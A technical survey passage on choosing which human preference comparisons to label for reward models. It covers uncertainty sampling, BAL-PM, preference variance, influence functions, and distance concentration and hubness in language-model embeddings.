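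BALD and ensemble disagreement need several plausible models, which takes a lot of compute when each one is large. Dropout takes less compute because it imitates an ensemble by switching off random parts of one network, though researchers dispute how good the resulting uncertainty estimates are. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a probability distribution over a small number of combined weights and update it after every label. They can then sample any number of reward models from it without training each one. The method matched or beat four alternatives in accuracy per label and ran much faster, but they tested it on simulated control tasks, not language models.

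### Why the top scorers are near-copies

BALD scores each comparison separately, but developers label hundreds at once. If a pool contains ten copies of the Swahili fever question, all ten score 0.53 bits and go into the batch. Their scores add up to 5.3 bits, although there is only 1 bit to learn about which of two ensemble members is right. The first label provides 0.53 bits, the second about 0.21, and each later one less. In a larger ensemble, a prompt that scored 0.3 because of an unrelated disagreement would be a better second choice than another copy.

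In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) demonstrated the problem on a pool of handwritten digits that contained three slightly noisy versions of each image. When they chose ten images per round, BALD did worse than random choice. Their alternative, BatchBALD, scores the batch as a whole, so that information shared by two images counts once. On the original digits, without the added copies, BatchBALD reached 90% accuracy with a median of 90 labels, compared with 120 for BALD.

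The joint score is hard to compute for large batches because a batch of b preference pairs has 2^b possible sets of labels, which is 16 for four pairs and over a million for 20. Kirsch and colleagues compute the score exactly for roughly the first four picks and then estimate it from random samples. Even a joint score can select redundant points. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) gives an example in which BatchBALD picks the same point twice because the score counts label noise there as something the model can still learn.

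Adding randomness takes much less computation. *PowerEvaluationBALD* (2021) proposes drawing the batch at random, with each candidate's chance proportional to its score raised to a power α. Setting α to zero gives random selection, and a very large α gives the top scorers. With α = 1, the Swahili question is about four times as likely to be drawn as the Python function, and with α = 2 about 20 times. This breaks up runs of copies, but the formula doesn't account for which prompts resemble each other.

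### An early negative result

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used ensembles to test three rules for choosing which human comparisons of Reddit summaries to collect, and none significantly beat random choice over five runs. They built each ensemble member from the same pretrained language model of 417 million parameters, gave it a new random final layer and trained it on a differently weighted version of the data. For each new label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and used a rule to choose one, until they had 4,096 labels. Under the first rule, they chose the comparison with the prediction closest to 50%, and under the second, the one with the largest variance across the ensemble. Under the third, Thompson sampling, they picked a random member and chose the item to which it gave the highest reward.

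To find out why, they trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth, which let them measure each ensemble's error exactly. Disagreement between members was a poor guide to where the ensemble's average prediction was wrong. The rank correlation between ensemble variance and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. The average predictions were still well calibrated, so a predicted 70% meant about 70%.

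Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. Ensembles had done better in earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, where they needed fewer labels in about three quarters of the tasks. The label noise also varied a lot between summaries, so the closest-to-50% rule would collect ties.

The experiment covers one narrow task, and random selection may do unusually well there. Drawing only 16 candidates at a time also limits what any selection rule can do. In the four-group example pool, only 15% of such draws would contain a Swahili prompt. The experiment is still strong evidence against assuming that an off-the-shelf ensemble of fine-tuned models will find the gaps.

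### BAL-PM: uncertainty plus prompt coverage

Melo and colleagues returned to the same Reddit comparisons with a method called BAL-PM (Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling). It works as follows:

1. A frozen language model reads every prompt and response once. Its hidden state at the end of the prompt represents the prompt, and its hidden state at the end of the response represents both together.
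2. The developer trains an ensemble of adapters, small networks that take these vectors as input, on the labels collected so far.
3. The ensemble gives each candidate pair a BALD score, U.
4. Each prompt gets a coverage score, e(x) = log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)/d.
5. The pair with the highest U + 0.01·e(x) joins the batch, the counts n are updated, and step 5 repeats until the batch has 320 pairs.

In step 4, D(x) is twice the distance from the prompt to its 13th nearest neighbour in the whole dataset, and n(x) is the number of labelled prompts within that neighbour's distance. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. The log D(x) term favours prompts from sparse regions, while the n(x) term lowers the priority of prompts that resemble ones already chosen. Together, the two terms estimate how much a prompt would add to the entropy of the labelled prompts.

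In the theory behind the formula, d is the length of the vectors. Melo and colleagues tuned it instead and settled on d = 1. The first labelled neighbour then lowers e(x) by 1, the second by a half and the third by a third. With d = 4,096, the penalty would be 4,096 times smaller and would hardly ever affect a choice. It is probably best to think of the term as a tuned penalty for repetition.

The pool had 92,858 pairs but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, an average of six to seven pairs per prompt. With BALD alone, about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct, and the first batch repeated some prompts more than ten times. BAL-PM's batches had almost no repeats for most of the run. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict human choices equally well on new Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, which were not in the pool. BALD alone was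 no better than random selection on Reddit, consistent with Gleave and Irving, but it did help on the news articles.

Removing either the uncertainty term or the coverage term from BAL-PM made its results worse, as did replacing BALD with plain entropy. BAL-PM also beat three methods that add randomness to BALD. When the base model grew from 7 billion parameters to 70 and 140 billion, BAL-PM's saving on Reddit stayed at 31% to 33% and BALD still gained nothing, so small base models don't explain BALD's failure.

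The coverage term can also find gaps that BALD misses. If all the adapters confidently make the same mistake about Swahili answers, BALD gives those prompts a score near zero, but BAL-PM can still pick them because they have no labelled neighbours.

It is less clear how much of the saving would carry over to other pools. The pool in this study had six or seven pairs per prompt, so repeats were a much bigger risk than in a pool with one pair per prompt, and limiting the pairs per prompt might have given part of the benefit. Melo and colleagues measured how well the reward models predicted human choices, but did not train language models with them. They also warn that the coverage term could favour nonsense prompts if these are scattered through the representation, a weakness it shares with k-center selection.

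### Uncertain pairs and useful pairs

A pair of responses that greatly improves a reward model isn't necessarily good for training the language model. Melikidze and colleagues' ActiveUltraFeedback provides the clearest evidence, although it selects responses rather than prompts. An ensemble of small networks predicts a reward and a margin of error for each of 30 responses to a prompt, and a selection rule picks two for a language-model judge to label. The table shows the gains over the starting model. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and the other column gives results on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

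| Rule for choosing the two responses | Gain after DPO (points) | Gain for reward model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax: most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling: two that may be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS: one that may be the best, one that may be the worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB: largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen: always a large and a small Qwen model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

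Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.8 points after DPO and 2 points for reward models as meaningful. By that standard, selecting for uncertainty was no better than random choice for reward models and clearly worse for DPO. Selecting for a large gap in quality between answers worked well for both. Melikidze and colleagues explain that pairing a strong answer with a weak one gives a clear signal, while pairing two similar answers gives a noisy one. The result agrees with Muldrew and colleagues' preference for large margins.

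DeltaQwen, which takes the large model's answer as the winner without any annotation, had the best average after DPO but by far the worst reward model. A developer who tested only the DPO model would have missed the problem.

### Preference variance

Guo and colleagues select whole prompts by their preference variance (PVar). With rᵢ as the reward model's score for response i, the formula is:

PVar(x) = average over all pairs i ≠ j of [σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − ½]²

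PVar is zero when all the responses have the same score and can't exceed 0.25. Unlike the simplest large-gap rule, it counts every pair of responses. Five responses with rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 have a PVar of 0.10, while rewards of 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5 give 0.15, although the largest gap is 5 in both cases.

The size of a prompt's DPO update has a proven upper limit proportional to the cube root of the prompt's preference variance (PVar), so cutting PVar to an eighth halves the limit. A high PVar doesn't guarantee a large or helpful update.

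The main experiments generated five responses per prompt, ranked the prompts by PVar and trained on half of them. The reward model also chose the winning and losing responses. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length.

| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
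| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The half with the highest PVar always beat the random half, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. Selecting by PVar also beat selecting by the largest reward gap on two other datasets, even when the reward model had only a billion parameters.

The top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts, mentioned earlier, reached a win rate of 37.0%, compared with a peak of 36.5% for the full dataset. Guo and colleagues describe the labels in that test as human, but Melikidze and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as synthetic data scored by a judge model, so the result is weak evidence about human annotators. The test also didn't include a random 10% of prompts for comparison, and that sample might have come close to the full dataset too.

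PVar can be low for the prompts that most need labels. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish good Swahili answers from bad ones and gives all five nearly the same score. PVar is then close to zero, and the Swahili prompts go to the bottom of the list. PVar can also be high when the reward model is certain about every pair, so it doesn't measure what the reward model has yet to learn. It seems better suited to choosing among prompts the reward model already handles well than to finding those it handles poorly. Scoring the whole example pool would also take 500,000 responses.

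### Contested prompts

Suppose a patient asks whether an illness is terminal. One response gives the prognosis plainly, the other softens it, and annotators split evenly. As with the poem, BALD would eventually stop selecting the prompt, while entropy would keep selecting it. The developer can't tell from either score whether the annotators were careless or want different things from a doctor.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, mistakes or unclear guidelines, and as signal when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Developers can fix the noise with better instructions, but they should record and study the signal. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It uses an annotator's reliability and confidence to gauge measurement error, and treats disagreement among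 reliable, confident annotators as a property of the question.

In practice, models don't separate these sources as cleanly as the formulas do. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) compared a model's uncertainty scores with how much people disagreed about the emotion in photographs of faces. The score for label noise correlated with human disagreement (0.66), as it should, but so did the score for epistemic uncertainty (0.59), so a rule based on the epistemic score would still have collected many ambiguous faces. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), a model's estimates of label noise tracked disagreement about emotions in text. Yet when the same model chose what to label, BALD's performance collapsed, while entropy and random choice stayed stable.

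Model uncertainty also can't replace asking people. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) compared 11 measures of difficulty across 29 models and found that the models' measures need not match human ones, including disagreement among annotators. A model can be confident about a contested prompt. If all the annotators so far came from a group that prefers a plain prognosis, every member of the ensemble may predict a 90% chance that the plain answer is preferred. None of the rules in this section would flag the prompt, and more prompts labelled by the same group wouldn't help, because the missing data are other people's preferences.

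### When to label the same prompt again

For training a reward model, a new prompt is usually more useful than another label on an old one. In the linear model, labeling the same pair again adds the same information matrix, while a new pair can add as much information and also cover new directions. Repeated labels also reduce noise slowly. If each annotator independently picks the majority's choice 70% of the time, a vote of three picks it 78% of the time and a vote of five 84%.

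Repeated labels make more sense when prompts are scarce. If a clinic can supply only ten good Swahili medical questions, labelling each five times may be better than labelling 40 more coding prompts. Repeated labels also help in a test set, where one wrong label causes every correct answer to that question to be marked wrong.

It is also useful to find out why a prompt looks uncertain. One label can't distinguish an even split from a 90/10 preference, but ten labels from different people usually can. At least eight of the ten will agree about 93% of the time if the true split is 90/10, and about 11% of the time if it is even. Collecting ten labels on each of 20 such prompts would take 200 labels, so a developer with a small budget would have to reserve this for prompts where the answer matters.

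Collecting extra labels from the same annotators after a delay shows whether they are consistent. If they often reverse their choices, the responses are probably too close in quality to rank or the guidelines are unclear. If they repeat their choices but differ from each other, the disagreement is more likely to be real, and labels from more groups of people would be more useful than new prompts.

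Taking a majority vote would then discard the information about disagreement that the developer paid for, because it gives a 6–4 split the same label as a unanimous vote. Training can instead use the share q of annotators who prefer *a*, with the loss −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when the model predicts p = q. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds such soft labels from four public datasets with several annotations per comparison, and trains reward models that predict both an average score and a spread for each response.

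## Using influence estimates to see which prompts are missing

Model uncertainty can't reveal the prompts on which a reward model is confidently wrong, such as the question about chest pain, where it scored the longer answer higher. Influence estimates start from known errors like this one. The developer labels a small validation set from the target distribution, then estimates how much each training pair raises or lowers the reward model's loss on that set.

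### Deriving the score

Suppose a developer has fitted a model by minimizing its average loss on N training examples. If one example gets slightly more weight, the minimum moves a little. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, give the standard derivation, which has three steps:

1. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero.
2. Extra weight ε/N on an example with gradient g upsets this balance. To restore it, the model's weights must move by about −(ε/N)·H⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss.
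3. If v is the gradient of the validation loss, this move changes the validation loss by about −(ε/N)·v'H⁻¹g.

The influence of the example is therefore

I = v'H⁻¹g

Setting ε to 1 adds a second copy of the example, and setting it to −1 removes it. A positive score means that the example lowers the validation loss, though some papers use the opposite sign. The score is high when a training step on the example would also reduce the validation loss. H⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that many training examples already constrain.

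In the linear reward model, let d be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other one, and let p be the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. The gradient is then −(1 − p)·d. If M is the information matrix and the subscript v marks a validation pair, another copy of the training pair would lower the validation loss by about

(1 − p_v)(1 − p)·d_v'M⁻¹d

This looks like a leverage score, but one of the two vectors comes from the validation pair, and the factors in front depend on the labels. The preferred response is shorter in the chest-pain pair but longer in most of the writing pairs. The feature differences for the chest-pain pair and those writing pairs point in opposite directions, so the score is negative, and the developer can trace the error to the writing pairs.

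### Cook's distance

Linear regression has an exact measure of influence, which the statistician R. Dennis Cook proposed in 1977. Cook's distance measures how far all the fitted values would move if one labelled example were missing:

D = [e² / (m·s²)] · [h / (1 − h)²]

Here e is the example's residual (its label minus its fitted value), h is its leverage, m is the number of features and s² is the noise variance. An example needs both leverage and a residual to have much effect. With four features and a noise variance of 1, an unusual prompt with a leverage of 0.5 and a residual of 0.1 has a distance of 0.005. An ordinary prompt with a leverage of 0.05 and a residual of 2 has a distance of 0.055, about 11 times as much. The unusual prompt has little effect on the model because a model fitted without it would still predict its label fairly well.

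Cook's distance also shows that the influence function underestimates the effect of removing an example, most of all when the example has high leverage, such as the only Swahili prompt in a training set. Removing an example changes the weights in linear regression by (X'X)⁻¹x·e/(1 − h), where e is the example's residual and h is its leverage, but the influence function leaves out the division by 1 − h. It therefore gives 95% of the true change when the leverage is 0.05 and only half of it when the leverage is 0.5.

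### A new prompt has no label

A developer can calculate these scores for past data, but a candidate prompt has no label and therefore no residual. *Salutary Labeling with Zero Human Annotation* (2024) describes this as a crucial challenge for active learning and assigns labels without human annotators. Doing so for preference data would defeat its purpose, which is to find out what people prefer.

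Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Selection for Active Learning*, instead estimate an unlabelled sample's expected gradient and calculate its influence from that. With preference pairs, the obvious way of doing this fails. Suppose the reward model gives response *a* an 80% chance of winning, and d is now the features of *a* minus those of *b*. The gradient will be −0.2·d if *a* wins and 0.8·d if *b* wins, so the average is

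0.8 × (−0.2·d) + 0.2 × (0.8·d) = 0

The two terms cancel for any probability, so every candidate would have an expected influence of zero. One solution is to take the probability from another source, such as a second model. If that source puts the probability of *a* at 40%, the average gradient is 0.4·d, and the candidate's score depends on how the two models disagree. Another solution is to average the size of the update and ignore its direction. Averaging g'M⁻¹g over the two labels gives p(1 − p)·d'M⁻¹d, which is the leverage score for preference pairs.

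Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, also use the size of the gradient update, but they argue that a large average isn't enough. If one response is gibberish, an annotator is unlikely to prefer it, but the update would be huge if that happened. This raises the average without making the pair informative. They therefore divide the average update size by its standard deviation, following the Sharpe ratio in finance, which compares an investment's return with its risk. One version treats the two responses as equally likely to be preferred, and the other uses the model's predicted probabilities.

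The table works through two invented pairs. (In DPO, the language model's gradients take the place of the features in d, but the algebra is the same.)

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that *a* wins | 80% | 60% |
| Length of d | 10 | 1 |
| Gradient size if *a* wins | 2 | 0.4 |
| Gradient size if *b* wins | 8 | 0.6 |
| Average and standard deviation, equal odds | 5 and 3 | 0.5 and 0.1 |
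| Sharpe ratio, equal odds | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Average and standard deviation, predicted odds | 3.2 and 2.4 | 0.48 and 0.10 |
| Sharpe ratio, predicted odds | 1.3 | 4.9 |

Both versions pick pair B, although a label for pair A would change the model several times as much. The length of d multiplies both the average and the standard deviation, so it cancels in their ratio. With equal odds, the ratio simplifies to 1/|2p − 1|, which depends only on how close the prediction is to 50%. The version with predicted odds ranks pairs the same way. The method is therefore equivalent to margin sampling, even though it is derived from gradients, and it has the same flaw of favoring ties and contested prompts. It also can't rank pairs before the first update if training starts from the reference model, because every prediction is then exactly 50%.

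Belakaria and colleagues tested the method with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3 8B on two preference datasets. In each round they drew 384 pairs and labelled the 64 with the highest ratios. The win rate against the datasets' preferred responses was up to 5% higher than with standard DPO. The two versions performed about equally well, as the algebra predicts. The experiments didn't test margin sampling or any other selection rule, so the gain is best read as evidence for choosing close pairs over random ones in this setting. This result conflicts with Muldrew and colleagues' finding that pairs with large gaps work better.

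### Similarity to a target set

Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix simplifies the influence estimate to the dot product v'g, which takes less compute. LESS (Xia et al., 2024) uses this kind of gradient similarity to find instruction-tuning examples that resemble a few examples of a target task. It selects from existing examples, so each prompt already has an answer.

For an unlabelled preference pair, the sign of the similarity is unknown, but its absolute value still shows whether a label would affect the validation loss. Suppose the validation set contains Swahili questions where the better answer uses the right medical term. A new pair would score high if only one of its responses used the right term, whichever response the annotator chose. Ranking candidates by gradient size alone would ignore the validation set.

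*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores training examples by how much the uncertainty about a chosen prediction would rise without them. The method approximates the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a margin of error. For single examples, the score agrees with classical influence, and for sets, it is higher when the examples are varied. In Gaussian process regression, the margin of error depends on which inputs have labels but not on what the labels are. A developer could therefore use the same calculation to estimate how much a new label would reduce uncertainty about the target prompts before collecting it.

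### Diagnosing the existing data

A developer can also avoid the missing labels by using influence only on data that already have them:

1. Label a validation set that includes every group in the target distribution.
2. For each validation pair, calculate the loss and the influence of every training pair.
3. Look for validation pairs with a high loss and sort them by the pattern of influence.
4. Collect and label new prompts that resemble the ones with too little support, then retrain and check whether the loss falls.

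| Loss on validation pair | Influence of training pairs | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | The model already ranks the pair correctly | None |
| High | All close to zero | No training pair is relevant | Collect similar prompts |
| High | Harmful, from other kinds of prompt | The model has overgeneralized | Collect prompts on which the habit fails |
| High | Strong in both directions, from similar prompts | Labels conflict | Check the labels and the guidelines |

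The developer needs to check the loss as well as the influence, because influence is also close to zero when the model gets a validation pair right and the factor 1 − p_v is small. The developer should add up the absolute values of the influence scores, because without a ridge term the training gradients sum to zero at the minimum, and so do the signed influences on any validation pair.

*GUILD* (2026) uses a related loop to collect demonstrations for robots. After each round, it estimates which tasks would improve performance most if people demonstrated them more often, then shifts collection towards them. It uses the loss on a small target dataset as a proxy for real performance. Attribution can only shift effort between tasks that already have demonstrations, so a separate stage proposes new tasks. A language model developer would have the same problem if no training pair came from the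 missing group of prompts, and would need embeddings or synthetic prompts to find candidates.

A high influence score also doesn't mean that more of the same data would help. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that in pretraining, the most influential past examples aren't necessarily the best ones to show the model next. For example, the first few pairs showing that annotators prefer code with tests may matter a great deal, while the hundredth adds almost nothing.

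### Experiments on preference data

Most experiments with human preferences use influence to clean up existing labels. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), Min, Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B reward models on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses in one experiment, and 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree too readily, in another. They then calculated each pair's influence on a validation set without the bias. A flipped pair had a more harmful score than an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% for guessing and about 60% for methods based on distance or model uncertainty.

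Human reviewers also checked the original labels of the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence on a validation set of concise answers. They judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random 100, so anyone paying for a second round of labels would find many more errors by relabelling the flagged pairs than a random sample. But 38 of the flagged labels were correct and 15 pairs were ties, so deleting everything the method flags would throw away good data.

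In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) found a much smaller benefit from deleting data. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, removed the pairs with the most harmful influence on 100 validation pairs, and retrained. Removing 10% of the data raised accuracy by 1.5%, but this gain was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. They had also discarded the posts being summarized to save computing time, so the experiment doesn't show which prompts matter.

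Their comparison with gradient similarity is more relevant to finding gaps. Gradient similarity was no better than random choice at identifying harmful pairs, but better than the full influence function at identifying helpful ones. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity rated most helpful, but only to about 56% when they used influence functions to choose the pairs. Gradient similarity, which takes less compute, may therefore be good enough for deciding what to collect more of, although this is one small dataset.

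Pairs with middling influence scores can be better to train on than the highest-scoring ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, calculated the influence of 5,000 pairs on a validation set of 3,000, split them into thirds by score, and continued DPO training on each third. Only the middle third produced a steady improvement on a separate test set. The test loss rose with the lowest third. With the highest third, it fell at first and then rose, which suggests that the model was overfitting to a narrow set of pairs.

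Calculating exact influence for these 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a one-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues developed a substitute that takes about five minutes. It combines the gap in implied reward with the difference in loss between the current model and a copy trained on the validation set, and keeps pairs with moderate values of both. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the 64% of the data chosen this way gave a win rate of 87.1% on AlpacaEval, compared with 78.4% for all the data and 75.9% for a random 64%. The chosen pairs varied from model to model, but overlapped more within a model family than between families. Both parts of the substitute require a label showing which response won, so it can't be used to choose unlabelled prompts.

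### What the validation set leaves out

Influence measures usefulness only for the prompts in the validation set. A random validation set of 100 prompts from the example pool has a 37% chance of containing no Swahili. In the linear model with separate features for each group, all Swahili training pairs would then have zero influence, and a developer who pruned by influence might delete them. With shared features, their influence would reflect only their effect on the model's performance in other languages.

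A single Swahili prompt isn't enough either, because it contributes only 1% of the average validation gradient. It is safer to calculate influence separately for each group and then combine the results using the target weights. Min and colleagues could detect biased labels with as few as 50 validation pairs, but at 50 per group, the four groups in the example would need 200 validation labels, which would use the entire budget. Influence estimates therefore suit a developer who already has a large labelled dataset better than one who is just starting.

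The validation pairs also need to match the training data in other respects. When Min and colleagues took their validation pairs from a different preference dataset, the detection rate for length bias fell from 80% to 62%. The validation set can't be used as a final test, because the developer has already used it to choose the training data.

### How far influence estimates can be trusted

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Basu and colleagues tested influence estimates in deep networks in 2020. According to *IMU* (2025), they found that the estimates are often brittle and frequently fail to predict the effects of retraining. Accuracy depended on the network's depth, width and regularization.

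Two training runs on identical data end with different weights because of random initialization and data ordering, and this noise can hide the effect of removing one example when the runs are compared. Hong and colleagues cite later work that attributes much of the apparent error in influence estimates to this randomness. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) includes the randomness in its definition of influence and estimates influence from a single training run. On instruction-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B, its method reliably detected poisoned examples that shifted the model's opinions.

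Influence functions may also estimate a different quantity from the one researchers first tested them against. Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that influence functions approximate the proximal Bregman response, which is roughly how the model would change if an example were dropped from the training loss while the model was kept close to its current weights and predictions. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) similarly treats gradient-based scores as approximations to further training of the finished model. This is useful to a developer who keeps training the current model on each new batch of labels, but less relevant to one who retrains from the original weights every round, as Muldrew and colleagues did.

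Researchers now usually test the estimates on groups of examples. They retrain a model on many random subsets of the data and calculate the linear datamodeling score, which is the correlation between the predicted and actual results. This takes a lot of computing. Hong and colleagues needed about 5,000 retrainings for each setting, even with small networks and 1,617 images of digits. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reduced the number of retrainings by a factor of two to five by correcting for training noise.

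The Hessian of a large model is too big to invert, so influence methods approximate it. K-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with a product of two much smaller matrices. TrackStar compresses the gradients by random projection and estimates the curvature from the compressed versions. Hong and colleagues found that more faithful approximations consistently predicted the effects of retraining better, but every method did worse in deeper networks.

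In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the most influential examples contain what the model learned from them. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For test sentences that only the model with the full data got right, they checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences came from the removed set. To isolate the pattern, they ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version of a test sentence minus that on an incorrect version.

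The share was as high as 86% for one grammatical pattern, but at most 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and 35% for facts. K-FAC was the most consistent method and gradient similarity was the weakest, which seems to conflict with Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's result. Many of the other influential sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. A plain keyword search found the reflexive pronouns perfectly, but it did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the other three patterns. A developer who looks for missing prompts by reading only the top few influential examples could therefore conclude that a group has support when the examples share only a name with it.

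Redundancy can cause the opposite mistake. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar that retrained 270 small language models, warns that influence functions may miss an effect that appears only when a whole group of similar sentences is removed. If 80 coding pairs all teach the same thing, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each looks unimportant. Adding up the absolute values of the scores within each group reduces this problem but doesn't account for interactions between examples.

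The developer can check this with a small reward model trained on fixed embeddings. Its loss is convex if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and refitting the model takes little computing. The developer can remove all 20 writing pairs, refit the model and see whether it still scores the long answer about chest pain higher.

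## How the scores behave with thousands of learned features

The worked examples gave each group of prompts its own feature, so a missing group always appeared as a missing direction. A language model represents a prompt with thousands of features it learned for another purpose, and a developer may have only a few hundred labels. Distances between prompts then become more alike, leverage scores depend heavily on the ridge term, and labelling the closest comparisons can be worse than labelling random ones. Retraining the model also changes the features.

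### Distances with little contrast

Suppose every feature were an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. With D features, the distance between two random prompts would be about √(2D), with a standard deviation of about 1 however large D is. With 3 features, that gives 2.4 ± 1, so some pairs are much closer together than others. With 4,096 features, it gives 90.5 ± 1, so almost all pairs are within a few percent of the same distance apart, an effect called distance concentration. Every prompt still has a nearest neighbour, but a slight rewording could change which prompt that is.

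A fixed radius is hard to set when distances concentrate in a narrow range. With 4,096 such features, one label would cover almost none of the pool at a radius of 87 and almost all of it at a radius of 94, so ProbCover's result would depend on a radius that the developer has little basis for choosing.

Learned features are correlated, so real embeddings concentrate less than this. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) measured distances between the last-layer hidden states of 50,000 text fragments, each 20 words long, in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*. With Pythia 6.9B and fragments from books, every distance was above 15 and only two were below 20, but the distances varied more than in simulated data. A developer can check a pool by comparing the distances between random pairs of prompts with the distances from prompts to their nearest neighbours. If the two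 sets largely overlap, the k-center radius gives little information about coverage.

Contrast also falls when all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, which is called anisotropy. If one feature is 100 for every prompt and the rest add 1,000 to the squared length, two unrelated prompts have a cosine similarity of 10,000/11,000, or 0.91. Subtracting the pool's average vector brings this back to about zero. It doesn't help when a few features vary so much that they determine which texts count as similar. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (Nielsen and Hansen, 2023) calls these rogue dimensions. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation limits their influence, but it also gives more weight to features that barely vary.

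### Hubs, and prompts that are nobody's neighbour

In high dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles once the average has been subtracted. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two unrelated prompts is then roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. Suppose prompts A, B and C have squared distances of 90, 100 and 110 from the centre. Their squared distances from a fourth, unrelated prompt at 100 are about 190, 200 and 210. A is the nearest of the three regardless of its topic, and it would also be the nearest to most other prompts, which makes it a hub. C may not appear on any other prompt's list of nearest neighbours.

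*GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026), a study of how to evaluate image generators, explains that deleting the hubs doesn't solve the problem, because the next most central points take their place. Hubs form because density is uneven. A point's nearest neighbours tend to lie towards denser regions, so points in those regions end up on many neighbour lists.

To measure hubness, a developer can list each prompt's ten nearest neighbours and count how many lists each prompt appears on. The average count is always ten, but the counts may be very uneven. Nielsen and colleagues call a point a hub if it appears on at least 100 lists. They also report the skewness of the counts, which is zero if the counts are symmetric around the average. They consider a skewness of 3 already high. The table shows their results for 50,000 fragments from a mixed collection of text. The cosine columns use vectors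 scaled to equal length, which gives the same neighbours as cosine similarity.

| Model | Skewness, Euclidean | Hubs, Euclidean | Hubs, cosine | Most lists for one fragment, Euclidean | Most lists for one fragment, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 12.4 | 404 | 156 | 887 | 455 |
| OLMo 7B | 3.6 | 41 | 41 | 220 | 220 |
| OPT 6.7B | 11.0 | 181 | 180 | 700 | 707 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.3 | 292 | 201 | 2,723 | 596 |
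| Llama 3 8B | 4.1 | 85 | 34 | 279 | 164 |

Most of the hubs were unrelated in meaning to their neighbours. Pythia's hubs included part of an arithmetic exercise and part of a blog comment about politics. The fragments start and end at random points in a text, so complete prompts might give different numbers.

Cosine similarity reduced the number of hubs in three of the models but made almost no difference in OLMo and OPT, probably because their vectors already have nearly equal lengths. These results qualify a more optimistic one in *Down with the Hierarchy* (Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman, 2025), which studied how often a nearest-neighbour search visits each point. With Euclidean distance, the visits became more uneven as the number of dimensions grew, but with cosine distance they stayed fairly even at 1,024 and 1,536 dimensions.

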